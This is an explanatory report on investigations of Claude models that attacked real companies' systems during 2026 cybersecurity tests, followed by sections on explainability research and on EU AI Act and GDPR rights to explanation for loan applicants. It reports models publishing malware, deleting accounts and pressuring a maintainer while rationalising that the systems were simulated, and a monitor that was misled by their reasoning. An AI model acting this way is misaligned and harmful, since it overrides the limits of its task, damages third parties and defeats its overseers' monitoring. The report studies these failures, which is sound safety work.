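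This damage does not consistently make planted faults easier or harder to find. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, an early technique that converts a layer's activations directly into candidate words, on 19 models from the other collection. The lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They then planted biases in medical models and tested the newer Jacobian lens on them. For a bias about patients' race, this lens also revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (0.49). For a bias about gender, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these correlations don't show that the damage caused the differences.

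Nobody can estimate a tool's success rate on natural goals by applying a standard discount to its rate on planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the parameters of a model with planted behaviour back towards those of the original model, which restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the planted behaviour.

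Faults that arose on their own can also serve as tests if someone later confirms the cause, as happened in part with the Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases are more realistic than planted ones, but they are a biased sample. Researchers know the cause mainly where an investigation succeeded, so the sample leaves out faults that no method could explain.

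## A worked investigation: why Claude models attacked real systems in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' computer systems during security tests. Nobody had planted the fault or knew its cause. To find the cause, Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning, questioned the models, reran them on edited transcripts, examined their activations and searched their training. They withdrew their first explanation during the investigation.

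### The incidents and the first explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where to look. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had attacked outsiders:

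- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public index of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real.

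Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, which they held because they had been told they were offline. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). It was cautiously optimistic because only the newest of the three models stopped.

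The July account already included some evidence that complicated its explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. AISI, which had meanwhile caught the same model attacking outsiders in its own tests, was more cautious about what the model believed. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's August statement that it couldn't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

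By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed to motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now thinks the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

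### The same evidence, read twice

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run, and in its written reasoning it mostly called the internet a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized that the systems were real, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so only three times, or about 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

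So the model could recognise the signs, but something in the context of the run changed how it read them. Anthropic calls this bias. But the copies were asked a question that nobody asked during the run, and they had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. Suppose they start with odds of 99 to 1 that it is simulated, and each sign is twice as likely to come from a real system. After one sign, the odds are still about 50 to 1 for a simulation. After seven independent signs, they are 128 to 99 for a real system. The prompt could therefore excuse the model for dismissing a few early signs, but hardly hundreds. However, the signs were not independent, because a simulation built to look realistic would produce many of them at once. Some of the gap between 1% and 79%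 may come from reasonable trust in a false prompt, but the comparison can't show how much.

The model also noted in five places in its written reasoning that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. This looks like indifference, but none of the five steps was itself harmful.

The same reasoning misled Anthropic's automated monitor. When the monitor read the whole transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning indicated that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

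### Asking the model

The researchers also cut off the transcript at many points and, at each one, asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects about 88% of the time. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

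Anthropic takes the early peak to suggest that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. The peak shows that the model could identify the risk when asked. But the question may have raised a possibility that the model wasn't considering at that point in the run, in which case the answer wouldn't explain why it acted as it did.

The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when they asked an ordinary question and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. Alternatively, the word "private" may prompt confessions, since people often confess in private notes. In either case, the answers depended on something other than the evidence about the network, so neither percentage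 measures what the model believed.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it backed away from the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. This is the best evidence of rationalisation in the model's answers, because nothing had changed except that someone had pointed out what the first estimate implied.

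### Changing what the model sees

If the July explanation is right and Mythos 5 attacked because it took the internet for a simulation, it should attack less often when the internet looks real. The researchers tested this by resampling, which here means editing the transcript just before a decision and running the model again many times from that point. Another Claude model generated the replies to Mythos 5's actions.

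| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, just before it committed to the plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs |
| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
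| A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before the decision | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

The first result may not refute the July explanation, even though the model wrote much more often that the target might be real and acted the same way. "Might be real" may have been a hedge that left its view almost unchanged, in which case we would expect little change in its behaviour. In a related test, the researchers added signs of reality at this point and an earlier one, then asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of runs, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the margins of error overlapped.

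The unambiguous line probably did change the model's view, and the model dropped its plan, as the July explanation predicts. The model may also have learned from the line that a registry outside the exercise would not lead to the flag. The search for a simulated alternative fits both readings. A version of the test in which the real registry clearly did lead to the flag would distinguish between them.

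These results therefore don't show that the belief was faked, but they do show recklessness. Someone who writes that a target may well be real, and knows that attacking a real one would be wrong, has reason to stop without waiting for proof.

The scope reminders led Anthropic to suspect momentum, a tendency to continue a course of action already begun. This pattern appeared in all three incidents. But an edited transcript with an earlier reminder also shows the model ignoring that reminder for several turns, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Inserting three turns of unrelated work between the reminder and the decision would test whether distance alone weakens the instruction.

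### Signs of unspoken doubt

The researchers then searched the model's activations for doubts it had not written down. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The lens found slightly raised readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's text called the environment simulated.

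These are weak signs, as Anthropic says. Autoencoders often produce false statements, so it would help to know how often the word "real" appears in this one's descriptions of simulated systems. The word is also ambiguous. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked.

The descriptions also mentioned rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the phrase may only describe the text. Šekrst and Geld raised this problem when they argued that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. The researchers could have edited the description and checked whether the model's next action changed, but they reported no such test for this run.

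Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is strange, since relying on the written reasoning produced the mistake in July. The more convincing evidence in the September assessment comes from comparisons, such as the same output judged with and without its context or the same decision with and without an added line. Anthropic partly agrees. Because AI models did most of the grading, it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

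### Two other models, two other explanations

Opus 4.7 never believed its target was a simulation. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It often assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

Resampling supported this account. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, Opus 4.7 still interacted with the real system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A banner on the company's own system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of that was only reading data. A note from the operator stopped the interaction completely. The attack therefore depended on the model assuming it had permission rather than doubting that the system was real. This is the clearest result in the investigation because the researchers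 varied the two separately. It doesn't excuse the model, which questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs when the researchers replayed the key moments.

The optimism in July about newer models rested partly on one run in which the research model stopped on its own. It had spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that the internet was a complete replica, but it later stopped. Reruns showed that this outcome was lucky. When the researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

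Whether the model stopped depended on what it took to be real. With a fictional company name in place of the real one, it never stopped. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped, while a neutral opening raised the stopping rate to only 14%.

They also told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. So part of the explanation is that the original test offered no honest way to give up. This part doesn't apply to Mythos 5, whose target was still running.

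### The same model in another test

UK AISI's incident provides a further check. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

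In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives when a long task no longer fits in its input. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 runs in 25.

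This is stronger evidence against the July explanation than anything in Anthropic's own resampling, because the model's stated view changed but its behaviour did not. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked after giving such answers. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all Claude models.

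The replays were unavoidably flawed because the environment really was simulated. A model that noticed this could have answered the question according to the story while acting on the knowledge that nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it noticed too often. Anthropic had the same problem with its own simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions there in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, and in every harmful run the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because models also judge situations to be fake when they are real.

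Momentum, rationalisation and indifference all remain possible explanations, and they may work together. Momentum from the most recent turns can't fully explain the attacks, because AISI had replaced those turns with a summary, although the summary still contained the plan. The quality of the models' arguments gives some support to rationalisation. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards a simulation rather than a real person. Indifference fits the 43% to 89% of attacking runs, depending on the model, in which models never mentioned harm to real people.

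To help separate rationalisation from indifference, researchers could give Mythos 5 a task that it can complete only if the internet is real, and show it the same evidence. If it now concludes that the internet is real, its reading of the evidence depends on its goal. If it still concludes that the internet is simulated, the cause is more likely a fixed habit of assuming it is in a simulation, perhaps from training.

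### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched for that cause but found no single one. Classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 2.0% late in it. The rate would probably have risen if training had been rewarding the habit. Most of the flagged cases were also unlike the incident. In the largest group, the model broke a rule because the automatic tests wouldn't check it.

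About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained a closer match. In tasks on mock websites, some of them impossible to complete as intended, the model guessed passwords or invented data and justified this on the grounds that the site was simulated, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but these episodes became rarer during training, and nobody has retrained the model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears.

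Anthropic did find an omission in the model's training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on impossible tasks where accepting failure was the only way to earn a reward. Employees preferred the other version, so Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The omission counts as a cause on Woodward's account, because adding the exercises changes the outcome. But it doesn't explain where the tendency came from, since the midway copy already had it.

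Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking was a cause. It trained another model on 80 tasks that could be cheated, and that model attacked a simulated version of a real website in 38% of runs. Mythos 5 never attacked the site in the same scenario. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to such attacks, but not that it did in Mythos 5.

### What the transcripts supplied

The investigation depended on the transcripts. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they learned of it only because Anthropic had kept records. The transcripts also supplied the order of events, the tool outputs that the copies judged, and the exact points from which to rerun the models.

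The transcripts were useful only once someone found the relevant ones. Anthropic's July search missed a set that the company came across in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to abandon the task with a command that didn't work, and then broke into a third party's system. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

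A transcript also doesn't show how the real internet would have replied to different actions, so the reruns needed a model to invent those replies. It doesn't always show that anyone was harmed, either. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model hadn't written about the harm.

### Independent review

The main findings come from interested parties. Anthropic trained the models, and AISI ran the tests in which its own incident occurred. The two worked closely together on the AISI case but published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affecting real people or organisations.

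METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees, for an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, is based solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the incident investigation by early December 2026.

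## What affected people and the law need from an explanation

Anthropic's researchers spent weeks finding out why their models had attacked real companies, whereas a refused loan applicant usually gets a letter. Even if every sentence in the letter accurately describes how the model reached its decision, it may not help her spot a mistake in her file, challenge the refusal or make a stronger application next time. Most experiments on whether explanations help people have studied those who use a model's advice to make decisions, as a loan officer does, rather than those affected by the decisions. European law also gives the applicant rights.

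### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The researchers made every version predict the same prices for these flats, so that only the presentation differed.

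People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's prices, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. The model's prices were far off for a few flats with odd layouts, such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting these errors than people who saw only predictions. This disadvantage disappeared when people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and when the researchers warned them that a flat was unusual. The formula probably distracted people from the flat itself.

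These results complicate Rudin's argument for readable models, since someone can follow every step of a scorecard and still not notice that it doesn't suit a particular case. They also suggest that a lender could cheaply guard against this by having loan officers assess an application before they see the score, and by flagging unusual files.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), another early study, used models about as accurate as the people they advised. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice too readily is called over-reliance.

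Over-reliance can be hard to detect because decisions can improve at the same time. Suppose a loan officer checks 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 66 correct decisions. If explanations raise both rates by 10 percentage points, she makes 72 correct decisions but accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Her accuracy improves only because she defers more often to a model that is usually right.

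*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with a right answer. People who received a model's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (4,589 participants). But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received predictions alone (7,706 participants, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

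Even the 1 point is doubtful. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the advantage of explanations was 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, so a lender can't expect much from replacing one kind with another. These averages also don't show whether people noticed more of the model's errors, for the reason the loan officer example illustrates.

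### Explanations written by language models

An explanation written by a language model can be more persuasive than a list of scores. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question twice.

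Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but sometimes they misled people with a plausible detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this as a clue to GPT-4's answer about police officers. The ALTAI checklist includes a question on whether organisations survey users' understanding, but surveys would miss this problem because these volunteers would probably have reported understanding GPT-4 much better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust.

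Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people answered, a model's prediction matched the human one about 60% of the time, while guessing would match about half the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human readers. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so their more encouraging results are limited evidence about people.

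Explanations don't always help language models predict a model's behaviour either. Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, whereas Mayne and colleagues had used structured case descriptions. Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of five predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confidently stated counterfactuals that were often wrong.

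In all these experiments, participants either make a decision or predict a model's output. None of them is affected by the result, as a refused loan applicant is. A more relevant experiment would give people loan refusals based on files with a planted mistake, such as someone else's debt, and count how many find the mistake and appeal. An explanation that does not improve a loan officer's accuracy might still help people do this.

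### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with records, notices and explanations in separate articles. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The lender is the deployer of its model, and also the provider if it built the model. Many of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

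| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (record) | High-risk systems can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 (documentation) | Providers give deployers of high-risk systems the information they need to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 (notice) | Providers ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI; deployers disclose deepfakes and some other uses | 2 August 2026 |
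| 86 (explanation) | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, but with doubts about existing systems |

The later dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The 2027 date covers systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring. The law firm Cuatrecasas calls these stand-alone systems in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

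Article 12, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, concerns only traceability. Article 13 comes closer to explanation. In the European Commission's text, a system's instructions must describe, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. But these instructions go to the lender, and nothing in the article entitles the applicant to see them.

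Article 50 doesn't help her much either. As the European Commission summarises it, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This covers a chatbot on the lender's website, but not a model that scores applications in the background. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed.

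The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment did not postpone this article, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

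A lender could still argue that it does not yet owe her an explanation, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. She could reply that Article 86 identifies these systems by a list in an annex, which lawmakers did not postpone. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle for her. When a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start to apply, Article 111 applies the Act to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. There are exceptions, including a 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities use. Read literally, Article 111 means that a private lender with an unchanged model might never owe her an explanation under Article 86.

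The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right. An AlgoSoc essay argues that the article may therefore add little to the existing right under data protection law. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

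### A refusal over ten euros a month

The applicant has a firmer right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to existing systems. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing of personal data, even if the model is a formula written by hand. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data, to be told whether such a decision was made, and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

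The EU's Court of Justice decided what the last of these means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but it gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment.

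Dun & Bradstreet had given CK incomplete information. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An expert appointed by the court thought she should receive the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

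On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and must show people which of their data the company used. It is meant to let them give their view of the decision and contest it. The Court ruled that handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because most people couldn't tell from either why they were refused. A company must give an explanation even when its model is complicated. This is stricter than the 2019 guidelines, which accept records and open communication as substitutes when nobody can explain a model's output.

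The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations, but the Court did not require it. The Court added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached the result of its actual assessment, including why this differed from the score it sent her.

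Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal to explain. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court did not require companies to give people enough information to check an explanation for themselves, although the expert had wanted this.

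The GDPR right also has a gap where a person makes the final decision. The Court narrowed it in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A credit score counts as an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. If a loan officer considers the score but makes her own judgement, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86.

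### What the lender could send the applicant

Several outputs in the table are true of the refused applicant with a stable job and high debt, but not all of them would meet the Court's standard.

| Output | How well it meets the standard |
|---|---|
| Log with her data, her score of 30 and the threshold of 50 | Lets her check her data, but doesn't explain the score |
| The parameters of a large network | Not enough, because she couldn't understand them |
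| Shapley values with baseline (0, 0): job +20, debt 0 | Correct, but suggests that her debt didn't matter |
| Shapley values with baseline (1, 1): job 0, debt −40 | Identifies the reason, but she needs to know what the comparison is |
| Counterfactual: with low debt, 70 points | Matches the form the Court suggested |
| A language model's own account of its decision | Doubtful until someone tests it on the model |

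A counterfactual is the best starting point, but it doesn't by itself show all the data the lender used. A better letter would be: "An automated model refused your application. Its score depends on whether you have a stable job and whether your debt is low. Our records show a stable job and high debt, which gave you 30 points. You needed 50. With low debt, you would have had 70." These five sentences give the applicant notice of the automated decision, the relevant part of the record, and an explanation that the lender can test by running the model once.

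If an applicant has neither a stable job nor low debt, and needs both to get the loan, the lender has to tell him so in its refusal letter. When any one of several changes would reverse a refusal, the lender could avoid picking the most convenient one by setting its rule for finding the change to report before it sees any applications. It should also say in the letter that other changes might work.

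Attribution graphs and descriptions from natural language autoencoders are unsuitable for a lender's letter explaining its decision to an applicant. They may help an engineer discover why a model treats debt oddly, but the applicant couldn't interpret a graph, and too many of the autoencoder's statements are false. A language model could still help write the letter, as long as the lender takes the facts from tests on the decision model and doesn't ask the language model to supply the reasons.

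### How an unfaithful explanation could pass

The Court wants explanations to be simple and to reflect the principles a company actually applied. It did not decide how much a company may distort those principles to keep an explanation simple. Suppose the lender explains its decisions with the simplified rule from earlier, 10 + 35A + 25B, which gets every decision right but some scores wrong. This rule gives the refused applicant 45 points instead of 30, so she would think she had only just missed the threshold. A court might accept the explanation as a reasonable simplification, since the lender needn't disclose its full algorithm, or reject it because the lender never applied that rule.

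A letter can also be true but leave out something important. If the lender's model also approves anyone whom a director has recommended, as in the earlier example, the applicant's debt is still a correct explanation of her refusal, but a recommendation would also have got her the loan. The lender might list "recommendations" among the data it considers without revealing that one is enough for a loan, so she would not know that she had grounds to complain of favouritism. Article 86 requires only the "main elements" of a decision, which gives the lender some freedom over what to mention.

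People who use a system's score may also misreport how much it influenced them. A loan officer might follow the score almost automatically, then write that she refused the loan after considering the whole file. She may believe this, but it would misrepresent the system's role, which Article 86 requires the lender to explain. Even if the lender's records showed that officers agree with the score in 99% of cases, this wouldn't prove that they rely on it, because they could have reached the same decisions without it. An authority could test this by giving officers the same files with altered scores and seeing whether their decisions change.

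The last two problems can arise even if the lender tries to obey the law. A lender that lies breaks the law but may not get caught. CK had reason to be suspicious because the good score she received didn't fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score and a plausible but false reason, she would not have had that reason to suspect anything.

Authorities can check an explanation more easily than an applicant can. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand access to all the information they need for their work, so they could test an explanation by running the lender's model with the applicant's debt changed. The July 2026 amendment also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems, and fine them for supplying misleading information.

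But such a test depends on what the lender has kept. Article 12 won't require automatic logging for credit scoring until December 2027, and a log doesn't preserve the model. If the lender has retrained its model and kept no copy of the old one, the authority may not be able to tell whether the letter was true.
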